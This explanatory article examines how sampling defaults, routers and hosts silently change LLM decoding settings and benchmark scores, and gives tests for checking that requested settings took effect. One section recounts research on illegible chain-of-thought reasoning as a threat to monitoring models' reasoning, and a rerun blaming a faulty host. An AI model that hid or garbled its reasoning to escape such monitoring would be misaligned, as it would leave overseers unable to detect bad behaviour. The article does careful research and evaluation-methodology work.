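Callers usually can't see which engine a host uses or how the host has configured it. If a host runs Llama 3.2 1B on vLLM's server with the standard options, a temperature the caller leaves blank becomes 0.6, but it becomes 1.0 if the host has set the server to ignore the developer's file. The host's API can also fill in blank settings before the request reaches the engine, which then treats the host's values as the caller's and uses them instead of the developer's.

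OpenRouter's documentation has given two conflicting accounts of what happens when a request omits a sampling parameter. In the one mentioned earlier, OpenRouter fills in certain values. According to its current page on sampling parameters, OpenRouter leaves the parameter out, the host applies its own default, and the defaults listed on the page are only conventional values.

If so, sending a listed default is not the same as omitting the parameter. The page lists 1.0 for temperature. If a host would have used the developer's 0.6 for Llama 3.2 1B, a caller who copies the listed value into a request raises the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 while appearing to keep the default.

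The harness writes the request, so the systems that receive it treat its values as the user's. If the harness sends temperature zero, that value overrides any later default, provided it isn't dropped along the way. Any setting the harness leaves out still depends on the router, host, engine and developer. If a paper reports only "temperature 0.7", its results may therefore come from one chosen value and several defaults.

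### The defaults in five frameworks

Masoudian and colleagues compared five ways of running a model: Transformers called directly, the same library through its "pipeline" wrapper, LangChain (which adds another layer on top of that), vLLM and Ollama. They list these defaults, with one set of values for all three routes through Transformers:

| Software | Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | Maximum output tokens |
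|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama 0.31.1 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | No cap |
| Ollama 0.31.1 | Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.1 | No cap |
| Ollama 0.31.1 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | No cap |
| vLLM 0.8.5, offline | All three | 1.0 | 1.00 | Off | 1.0 | 16 |
| Transformers 4.57 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Transformers 4.57 | Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.0 | 20 |
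| Transformers 4.57 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.1 | 20 |

Gemma 3 has the same temperature, top-p and top-k in Ollama as in Transformers because its Modelfile repeats the developer's values. The other two models use Ollama's defaults. Ollama's default repetition penalty was 1.1, which can lower scores in arithmetic and code, until it switched to 1.0, probably after version 0.31.1. Qwen also set the penalty to 1.1 in the file for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

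The vLLM row is accurate for a script that passes an empty SamplingParams object, but not for vLLM's server. Masoudian and colleagues read the row from such an object and conclude that vLLM ignores the developer's file. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the server applies the file if there is one.

### How far the defaults move scores

Masoudian and colleagues tested the three models in the table on six benchmarks, using each of the five frameworks. Four benchmarks test factual knowledge: MMLU, TriviaQA and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. BBQ and StereoSet test for social bias. All runs used 16-bit precision on one consumer graphics card.

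They used four modes, each leaving more to the software than the one before:

- greedy decoding with a cap of 256 tokens
- sampling with the same values everywhere (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, top-k 50, repetition penalty 1.1 and a cap of 256)
- each framework's defaults, but still with a cap of 256
- each framework's defaults for everything, including length

They collected one answer per question in the greedy mode and five in the others. For each model and benchmark, they put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated the variance across the five frameworks, and averaged the results. Dividing each increase by the final variance gives its share:

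| Mode | Variance between frameworks | Increase | Share of final variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.00074 | 0.00074 | 39% |
| Matched sampling | 0.00112 | 0.00038 | 20% |
| Defaults, fixed length | 0.00118 | 0.00006 | 3% |
| All defaults | 0.00190 | 0.00072 | 38% |

About 39% of the variance remains under greedy decoding, and about 38% appears only when each framework also sets the length. The default temperatures, top-p values and penalties add just 3% over matched sampling, even though they look very different in the earlier table.

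The effect of a token cap depends on the kind of answer. A cap of 16 or 20 tokens leaves room for the letter of a multiple-choice answer but can cut off a sentence. On the factual benchmarks, which include free-form answers, lifting the cap raised the average gap from direct Transformers from 0.8 to 4.7 points for Qwen2.5 and from 0.4 to 4.2 for Gemma 3, but lowered it from 9.5 to 7.9 for Llama 3.2. On the bias benchmarks, which only require choosing between options, the gaps for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 barely changed.

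An evaluator reading the responses would probably notice that they were cut off at 16 tokens and raise the cap, so this large effect is one of the easier ones to catch.

Masoudian and colleagues call the 39% structural, meaning it comes from differences such as prompt formatting, tokenization and rounding, which matching the decoding settings can't remove. Some of it clearly is structural, because LangChain uses the same engine and weights as direct Transformers but handles prompts differently, and it moved Llama's greedy scores by an average of 4.9 points. Converted weights are another possible cause of the differences with Ollama.

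But a decoding default probably explains part of the 39%. Under greedy decoding, vLLM matched Transformers almost exactly on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, but differed by an average of 2.5 points on Qwen2.5. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this difference to rounding in vLLM's attention code. However, they don't list a repetition penalty among their greedy settings. If they didn't set one, Transformers would have taken 1.1 from Qwen2.5's file, while vLLM would have used 1.0. For the other two models, both libraries would have used 1.0.

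Two other results fit this explanation. Ollama, which also defaulted to a penalty of 1.1, stayed closer to Transformers on Qwen2.5 than vLLM did. When every framework used a penalty of 1.1 in the matched mode, the average gap on Qwen2.5's factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 to 0.7 points, even though sampling would normally add differences. Rerunning Qwen2.5 greedily with the penalty set to 1.0 in every framework would settle the question.

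The 20% from matched sampling is also hard to attribute to chance, as Masoudian and colleagues do. Their smallest benchmark has 817 questions with five answers each. Even if every answer were an independent coin flip, the variance of a score would be only 0.25/4,085, or about 0.00006, compared with the observed increase of 0.00038. More likely, the frameworks apply the same values differently. For example, the repetition penalty covers a shorter stretch of text in Ollama than in Transformers.

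The list of defaults may also be incomplete. Its entries are identical for calling Transformers directly and for using its pipeline wrapper, and with matched settings the two differed significantly in only 2 of 33 comparisons. With default settings and a fixed length, they differed significantly in 17. Identical defaults would not cause that increase, so the wrapper probably applies a default missing from the list.

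The shares also depend on the order of the modes. Because the settings interact, releasing length before the others might have given it a larger or smaller share. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that their split is sequential and not an exact causal breakdown. They also tested only very small models on benchmarks of short English questions, with no code, mathematics or long reasoning, so the percentages may be quite different for a large reasoning model.

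### What developers recommend

A developer's recommendation is often more detailed than its file. The values below for DeepSeek and Kimi come from Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *AIDABench*, a benchmark of 603 data-analysis tasks. Those for the Qwen models come from Qwen:

| Model | Mode or task | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3 | Non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
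| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Non-thinking, reasoning tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 or 1.0 | 20 or 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Non-thinking | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Thinking | API ignores it | API ignores it | API ignores it |
| Kimi K2 | Thinking | 1.0 | Provider's default | Provider's default |
| Kimi K2 | Turbo | 0.6 | Provider's default | Provider's default |

Qwen3 has a lower default temperature with thinking on, while Kimi K2's thinking version has a higher default than its turbo version, so there is no general rule that reasoning needs a lower temperature.

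Recommended output lengths differ even more from the engines' defaults. Qwen suggests 16,384 output tokens for most queries to Qwen3-Instruct-2507, a non-thinking version. That is 1,024 times vLLM's offline default of 16.

The two values in some cells for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B come from the mismatch on the model's Hugging Face page mentioned earlier. These were the full sets for reasoning tasks with thinking off:

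| Section of the page | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended sampling parameters | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Best practices | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40 | 2.0 |

The user who reported the mismatch didn't say which values Qwen kept when correcting it. Anyone who tested the model before the correction and reported only using "recommended settings" could have used either set of values.

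Yang and colleagues avoid most of this ambiguity by reporting the settings they used for each model. They followed the providers' recommendations, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran at temperature 0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 1.0 in the same ranking. But for the two Kimi models, they list top-p and top-k only as "default". If the provider changes those defaults, nobody will be able to repeat the test from the paper alone.

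### What a default is for

Default sampling values differ partly because the people who set them have different aims. A model's developer wants good answers from that model and can test different values to find the best ones. An inference engine has to run thousands of models, so its makers can't tune a temperature for each. A temperature of 1.0 with no truncation is the natural default for all of them because it leaves each model's probabilities unchanged.

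Length caps have more to do with money. Modular's *Inference Parameters* notes that a maximum output length is commonly used to "bound latency and cost". A host with many customers on the same hardware has good reason to set a low cap, but an evaluator testing whether a model can solve a hard problem needs a high one.

The right default for a benchmark depends on what it is supposed to measure. The developer's values are the best starting point for testing how well a model can perform. Their drawbacks are that the developer may have chosen them to do well on benchmarks, and that models then run at different temperatures. But applying the engine's constants to every model doesn't have a neutral effect on scores either. Qwen3 in thinking mode would run at temperature 1.0 with no truncation, which Qwen doesn't recommend, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking would run almost exactly as its developer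 advises.

The inference engine's built-in defaults are better suited to studying the model's probabilities, such as how often it would produce a rare harmful answer without token filtering. Leaving all parameters unset, as with effort levels, shows what ordinary users get, but only from the service tested and at the time of the test.

Evaluators who run their own engine can look up the values it uses for blank settings, as Masoudian and colleagues did by querying each framework. A host's customers usually have to rely on the host's documentation. By default, vLLM's server also attaches a fingerprint to each response, containing the server's version number and a short code computed from its configuration. Evaluators can use a change in the fingerprint to notice that the server has changed, but the fingerprint doesn't show which values the server used, and the host can replace it or turn it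 off.

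## Settings that are requested but not applied

Evaluators can avoid most of the uncertainty about defaults by sending every decoding setting explicitly. This works only if the value reaches the engine unchanged, and it can fail to do so in several ways:

| Failure | What happens to the requested value | What the caller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Software between the caller and the model removes it | A normal response |
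| Ignored | The service accepts it but doesn't use it | A normal response |
| Rejected | The service refuses the whole request | An error |
| Rescaled | The service converts it to another value | A normal response |
| Capped | The service enforces a lower limit on length | A shorter or empty response |

Unless the request returns an error, the harness usually logs the value it sent, and a paper may then report that value as the one the model used.

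### Dropped by a router or client library

By default, OpenRouter can send a request to a host that doesn't support all of its parameters, and the host will ignore any it doesn't recognize, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*. Turning on the require_parameters option restricts the request to hosts that support every parameter in it.

If only some hosts support tools, a structured output format or the verbosity setting, OpenRouter sends requests that use them to those hosts. It also sends a request with a length cap only to hosts that support a response of that length. It does not select hosts this way for temperature, top-p or the penalties.

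By default, OpenRouter picks a host at random for each request, favouring those with better prices, speed and reliability, and it adjusts these preferences within minutes. The requested temperature could therefore apply to some questions in a benchmark and not to others.

LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single interface to many model services, stops with an error if a script sends temperature 0.2 to a model that doesn't support temperature. According to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*, it removes the parameter only if the user turns on drop_params. Someone running one script on twenty models has a good reason to do that, since otherwise a single model can halt the run. But the temperature setting then applies to only some of the models in the results.

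Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its reasoning effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. The verbosity setting controlled effort on those models instead, and it still takes priority if a caller sends both. Anyone who used the effort setting to compare Claude Opus 4.6 at low and high effort through OpenRouter before that date probably ran the same configuration twice.

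LiteLLM had a similar gap when it added support for Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Day 0 Support* explains that LiteLLM translated all five effort values, from low to max, into the same instruction to use adaptive thinking.

A router can also add a value that the caller never sent. OpenRouter documented this practice in June 2026, but by November its documentation had changed to the account described earlier, in which the host applies its own default. Readers can't tell from the new wording whether the router's behaviour changed or the old page was wrong, so they can't use the documentation to determine which temperature applied to a mid-2026 run that doesn't report one.

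### Accepted without effect

DeepSeek's API accepts temperature, top-p, presence penalty and frequency penalty settings in thinking mode but ignores them. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says they cause no error "for compatibility with existing software". Thinking is on by default, so a caller who sets temperature to zero and leaves the other settings at their defaults does not get greedy decoding, and no error reports this.

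A researcher who tested DeepSeek V4 Pro at five temperatures through this API would get five scores that differed only by chance, and might wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't affect the model. The weights are open, so the researcher could repeat the experiment on rented hardware, where the temperature settings would take effect, and might get a different result.

Moonshot AI tells callers of its Kimi K2.6 model that they can't change the temperature, top-p or either penalty. Its *Model Parameter Reference* lists top-p as fixed at 0.95 and both penalties as fixed at 0, but doesn't give the temperature's value. For the older Kimi K2 models, the same page lists ordinary defaults. A Chinese version of the page shows the restrictions on all three models it compares.

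### Rejected with an error

Anthropic removed user control of temperature, top-p and top-k in Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The API returns a 400 error (invalid request) if a request sets any of them to a non-default value, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). AIDABench ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, and the same request to Opus 4.7 would fail.

Other Claude models reject certain combinations of settings. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told users to send only one of temperature and top-p, because sending both causes an error. On Claude Opus 5, turning thinking off at xhigh or max effort returns a 400 error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

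OpenAI has similar restrictions. A user in the developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes the error that GPT-5 mini returns for a temperature of 0.2: "Only the default (1) value is supported." Some later OpenAI models accept a temperature, but only with reasoning effort set to none. A user in another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, points out that a request that sets a temperature but not an effort level works on GPT-5.4 and fails on GPT-5.5, because the two models have different default effort levels.

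An error is the safest of these failures for an evaluator, since a failed request can't produce a misleading score. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Amazon's Bedrock service, and users' requests failed. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor acknowledged "a bug on our side". The risk comes from the obvious fix, which is to stop sending the temperature. This is harmless in a code editor but changes the experiment in a benchmark.

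OpenRouter ignores the three sampling parameters on Opus 4.7. A request to run the model at temperature zero fails when sent to Anthropic, but succeeds through OpenRouter at the default temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Converted to another value

DeepSeek rescaled temperatures for its V3-0324 model, released in March 2025. In the model's documentation, DeepSeek explains that the best temperature for the model was 0.3, but that many people called the API with the usual default of 1.0. DeepSeek therefore made a requested 1.0 produce an actual 0.3. For requests up to 1.0, DeepSeek gives the rule as:

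$$T_{\text{model}} = 0.3 \times T_{\text{api}}$$

In the earlier five-token example, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raises the top token's probability from 50% to about 89%. A host that served the same weights without DeepSeek's rule would sample at 1.0, so two papers could both correctly report a requested temperature of 1.0 even though one used outputs sampled at 1.0 and the other used outputs sampled at 0.3.

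The rule also affects careful users. Someone who read that 0.3 was the best temperature and sent it to the API would be sampling at 0.09, which is close to greedy decoding. At that temperature, the top token in the example has a probability above 99.9%.

DeepSeek converts effort levels as well. Its documentation for the V4 models gives this table:

| Requested effort | Effort on V4 Flash | Effort on V4 Pro |
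|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High |
| High | High | High |
| Xhigh | High | Max |
| Max | Max | Max |

Under these rules, a test of V4 Pro at low and high effort would show no benefit from the higher level, because both requests run at high. A comparison of Pro and Flash at xhigh would run Pro at a higher effort level. DeepSeek announced that it would change the mapping for Pro in early August 2026, so the effort level actually used for a Pro score labeled "low" depends on when the test was run.

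### Epoch AI's test of hosts

Epoch AI looked for such failures by running GPQA Diamond on several open-weight models through many hosts. The models were gpt-oss-120b at all three effort levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI ran the benchmark four times for each configuration and kept everything except the host constant.

Scores differed between hosts for every model, and Epoch AI traced some of the differences to specific faults:

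| Fault | Hosts affected |
|---|---|
| Lower length cap than advertised, even when the request set a higher one | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| Empty or cut-off responses before the cap | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| Too many requests refused, mainly for GLM-4.6 | Fireworks through OpenRouter, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Wrong effort level for gpt-oss | Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter |

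Only the caps and the effort level are decoding settings. In the results, the early cut-offs look like the effect of a low cap, but raising the cap wouldn't fix them. Refused requests lowered scores because Epoch AI retried a refused question up to three times and then marked it wrong. It doesn't normally do this in its published benchmarks, so the scores in this test partly reflect how busy the hosts were.

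OpenRouter's rule is to send such requests only to hosts that support the requested length, but a router has to rely on some record of what each host supports. If OpenRouter uses the advertised limits, a request for 60,000 tokens could go to a host that stops much earlier.

The Bedrock fault was easy to see once someone tested all three effort levels, because the model scored about the same at each. In OpenAI's own tests, the model scored 13 points higher on this benchmark at high effort than at low. An evaluator who tested only high effort would have had a single plausible score and no sign of the fault.

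Epoch AI also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Independent evaluators usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out, which is when its hosts are most likely to have faults.

### Artificial Analysis's comparisons

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis ran the model on AIME 2025 at high effort through eleven hosts, 32 times each. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores and updated them five days later, after some hosts had made fixes:

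| Host | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Parasail's shortfall and Amazon's small decline each amount to one problem and could be chance.

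Azure's score has the clearest explanation. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft said that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. Azure's scores before and after the fix almost exactly match OpenAI's own results for the model at medium and high effort, so the ignored setting is enough to explain the whole gap.

Amazon's scores are also close to what medium effort would give, and Epoch AI later found that Bedrock wasn't getting the right effort level through OpenRouter. The wrong effort level is therefore a plausible cause, but Amazon had not given Willison an explanation, and the fault Epoch AI found may have been in OpenRouter.

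CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so compression probably explains most of its low score. Excluding CompactifAI, the gap between the best and worst hosts on 15 August falls from 57 points to 13.

A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a regular product, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which launched on 4 August covering GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis runs each model on its own hardware as a reference and expresses each host's score as a percentage of that reference. The index gives equal weight to tool calling, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and reasoning over long documents.

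Length caps most clearly lowered scores for GLM-5.2. The hosts with the tightest limits scored at most half as high as the reference on Humanity's Last Exam. With gpt-oss-120b, some hosts produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested level. Some scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, and Artificial Analysis attributes this gap to how hosts read and format tool calls. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

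Version 1.1 of the index, released on 9 November, runs the long-document test 25 times instead of 10, which narrows its margin of error. It also corrects the answers to two questions. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* now gives the full reference configuration for six models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss-120b.

A host's score on the index is good evidence of how well it served a model on the date of the test, at the settings Artificial Analysis used. It doesn't prove that the host applies the settings callers request. Artificial Analysis uses the developer's recommended temperature, or 0.6 for reasoning models without a recommendation, together with the highest reasoning mode and longest output that each host supports. A host that ignored all requested temperatures and always used the developer's value would score just as well as one that applied them.

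### The paper on illegible reasoning

A fault at a host can also affect research on a model's behaviour. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Arun Jose, NeurIPS 2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 and some other models often filled their reasoning with nonsense phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. This mattered for safety because some researchers hope to detect bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. The problem also grew with the difficulty of the question, which suggested that this monitoring might fail when it was most needed.

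The blogger nostalgebraist had often used R1 through OpenRouter and rarely seen anything like this, except from hosts that seemed to have set the model up badly. In April 2026, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code and a different host. Both versions used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond without the answer choices, sampled three responses to each, and had GPT-4o score how hard the reasoning was to read:

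| | Targon (original host) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The paper gave a higher figure, 29.4%, for responses scoring 7 or above. nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data, but using it would make the contrast with Novita larger.

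Novita's answers were more accurate than Targon's, which is evidence that Targon was the host at fault. If Targon had served the true R1 and Novita a tidier but weaker version, Novita should have been less accurate. Novita's lead was larger where Targon's reasoning had been illegible. On questions with an average illegibility of 7 or more at Targon, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Some of that 30-point gap probably comes from selecting questions on which Targon had done badly, but selection can't explain the gap across all 100 questions.

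Jose found the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that the results had been "contaminated by bad inference setups" and that some of the paper's claims therefore lacked good evidence. Jose also regretted relying on OpenRouter's labels instead of running a capability test on each host, which would have shown which one served the model properly. But Jose defended part of the work, including the evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and thought the results for Qwen's model probably depended less on the host. A commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* had also struggled to reproduce the R1 results.

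Nobody has shown that a decoding setting caused the nonsense. Quantization is an unlikely explanation by itself, because both hosts appear to have served R1 with 8-bit weights. Temperature is a plausible cause. Jose recalled that a low temperature reduced the illegible reasoning, and nostalgebraist compares the nonsense to tokens picked almost uniformly from the vocabulary, which a very high temperature produces. But a bug in the engine or damaged weights could do the same.

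According to the paper, the models returned to perfect coherence in their final answers. This counts somewhat against a simple temperature error, because an engine normally applies the same temperature to the answer as to the reasoning. Running R1 on known hardware at several temperatures would show whether temperature alone can produce this pattern, but not what Targon did in 2025.

nostalgebraist also tried Azure, where many responses had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of room while reasoning. Changing hosts to escape one fault can therefore introduce another.

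### How to check that a setting took effect

An evaluator who uses a router should first choose a single host. On OpenRouter, this means naming the host, turning off fallbacks and turning on require_parameters. One host can still offer several versions of a model. DeepInfra, for example, has both an 8-bit and a "turbo" version of Gemma 4 31B, and a request that names only "deepinfra" can go to either.

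These options depend on what hosts declare about themselves, so a direct test is still useful. For temperature, the evaluator needs a prompt with two possible one-token answers and a known split between them, such as 70% and 30% at temperature 1. Dividing the logits by $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/T}$$

| Actual temperature | Share of answer A |
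|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0 | 100% |

A hundred draws are usually enough to tell a temperature of 1.0 from 0.5. An evaluator who requests 0.5 could treat 78 or more A answers as a sign that the host applied it. A host that still used 1.0 would then pass by luck about 5% of the time, and a host that used 0.5 would fail about 3% of the time. Smaller differences need many more draws, about 1,600 to tell 0.7 from 0.6 with similar reliability.

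The test works only with thinking turned off, because a chain of thought before the answer breaks the simple relation between temperature and the split. All requests must also go to the same host. If 60% of them went to a host that applied 0.5 and the rest to one that ignored it, answer A would appear about 79% of the time, as it would at a temperature of 0.65, which neither host used.

An evaluator who doesn't know the true split can still detect a host that ignores the temperature setting by comparing results at two requested temperatures, because the split won't change. But this comparison can't detect a rescaling like DeepSeek's. A requested 1.0 would give answer A 94% of the time, and a requested 0.5 would give it almost every time. A host that applied the requested temperatures would produce the same results on a prompt with a true split of 94 to 6. Finding the true split requires running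 the weights on known hardware, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

Top-p is easier to check with the same prompt. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.5 should remove answer B, so a single B shows that the host didn't apply the setting. If the host ignored it, ten draws would contain no B only 3% of the time.

A random seed, which is supposed to make sampling repeatable, can also be dropped before it reaches the sampler. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* recommends sending one batch of identical prompts with the same seed and another with different seeds. If the two batches vary equally, something has probably dropped the seed. With the 70/30 prompt, twenty draws from a host that ignored the seed would all agree less than one time in a thousand. Rounding differences can cause some disagreement even when the seed works, so the evaluator should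 look for a clear difference between the batches rather than perfect agreement within the same-seed batch.

To check whether an effort setting was applied, an evaluator can send a few dozen hard questions at low and high effort and compare the average number of reasoning tokens. This would have exposed the faults at Azure and Bedrock without scoring answers on a full benchmark. To check the length cap, the evaluator can request a very long list and see where the response stops. In existing results, a cluster of responses that end at exactly the same length, below the requested cap, suggests a hidden limit.

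Developers sometimes provide tests for hosts of their models. Willison notes that OpenAI added one to its gpt-oss code so that hosts could check their tool calling and other features. Moonshot AI uses its vendor verifier to compare other hosts of its Kimi models with its own API, and it publishes the results. In some early tests, hosts' similarity to the official API was as low as about 50%. A low figure shows that a host behaves differently, but it doesn't identify the cause. The same comparison for Kimi K2.6 requires sending the other host a top-p of 0.95 and penalties of 0, the values that Moonshot's API enforces, because otherwise the request itself could cause the difference.

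## How much decoding settings move capability scores

Even when a host applies every setting exactly as requested, two evaluators can get different scores because they request different values. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA Diamond. All four use the same 198 questions, but their default temperatures differ:

| Program | Publisher | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
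| simple-evals | OpenAI | 0.5 |
| openbench | Groq | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss evaluation code | OpenAI | 1.0 from the command line |

The prompts differ too. For example, simple-evals and openbench ask for a final line in the form "Answer: A", while the gpt-oss code asks only for one of the four letters.

Research papers vary even more. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, collected the settings that developers of open reasoning models used for AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. These are some of them:

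| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Maximum length (tokens) | Responses per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| s1.1-32B | 0 | Not given | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

Some of these choices have good reasons. Oat-Zero and LIMR, for example, build on Qwen's mathematics models, which Hochlehnert and colleagues also limited to 4,096 tokens in their tests. Generating 64 responses for s1.1 at temperature zero is harder to explain, because the responses would differ only through rounding and so add much less information than 64 sampled responses.

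### Small differences and small tests

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with several combinations of prompt and temperature. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

A 6-point range may sound large, but 198 questions give an imprecise score. If a model has a 77% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of one run is:

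$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.030$$

If a single run's score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Two runs with the same true accuracy would then differ by 6 points or more about 16% of the time. Among four such runs, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 6 points on average.

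The formula somewhat overstates the noise between runs, because every run uses the same questions and a model gets some of them right or wrong every time. Suppose a model always answers 60% of the questions correctly, always misses 10%, and has a 57% chance of getting each of the rest right. Its average is still 77%, but the standard error between runs falls to about 2 points. Epoch AI saw variation of about this size when it repeated the same setup, which supports chance as the explanation.

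The test doesn't rule out an effect of temperature. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, an evaluator would need roughly 16 runs of each setting if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, or 35 if it is 3.

Other tests have also found small or uncertain effects. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a study of mental imagery in language models, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0.1, while the APIs for Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models fixed the temperature at 1.0. Gemini scored well below the others. To check whether the low temperature was the cause, the study tested the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0 and found no significant difference. This makes temperature a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for the older model.

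*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on 60 mathematics problems under greedy decoding and averaged 60.0% over three samples at temperature 0.6. The researchers conclude that temperature doesn't fundamentally change the model's ability to reason. That may be true, but a gap of about 7 points would matter a great deal in a comparison between two models, though with only 60 problems it amounts to four answers.

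Temperature also had modest effects in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of the combinations. It would have been best in only about 25% if temperature made no difference, so the result suggests that low temperatures helped accuracy on this task. For the longest documents, of 200,000 tokens, accuracy at the best and worst temperatures usually differed by less than 2 points. Choosing a better model or shortening the documents made more difference than changing the temperature.

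### A 40-point difference on CyberMetric

Averages like these can hide a very large effect on one model. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark was CyberMetric, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions. Its creators specify temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50 in their paper, but the script they released sets none of these, and in practice it decodes greedily. The audit compared the two configurations:

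| Model | Greedy | Settings in the paper | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 96.2% | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.8% | 96.6% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.2% | 91.0% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.6% | 89.6% | −2.0 |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 89.8% | 86.8% | −3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.4% | 83.4% | −3.0 |
| Primus-Nemotron-70B | 19.2% | 30.6% | +11.4 |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 17.2% | 57.2% | +40.0 |
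| Gemma-4-31B | 4.0% | 4.8% | +0.8 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 1.0% | 2.8% | +1.8 |

Scores for eight of the ten models changed by 3 points or less, but the score for Primus-Merged, a model specialized for cybersecurity, changed by 40 points. A researcher who ran the released script and one who followed the paper could both correctly say they used CyberMetric, but they would reach very different conclusions about how good Primus-Merged is.

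The low scores come from the last line of the prompt, which gives the reply format as "ANSWER: X" without defining X as a letter from A to D. Under greedy decoding, Primus-Merged often continued the instructions as if they were unfinished, adding for example that X is the letter of the correct answer. The harness found no answer and marked the question wrong.

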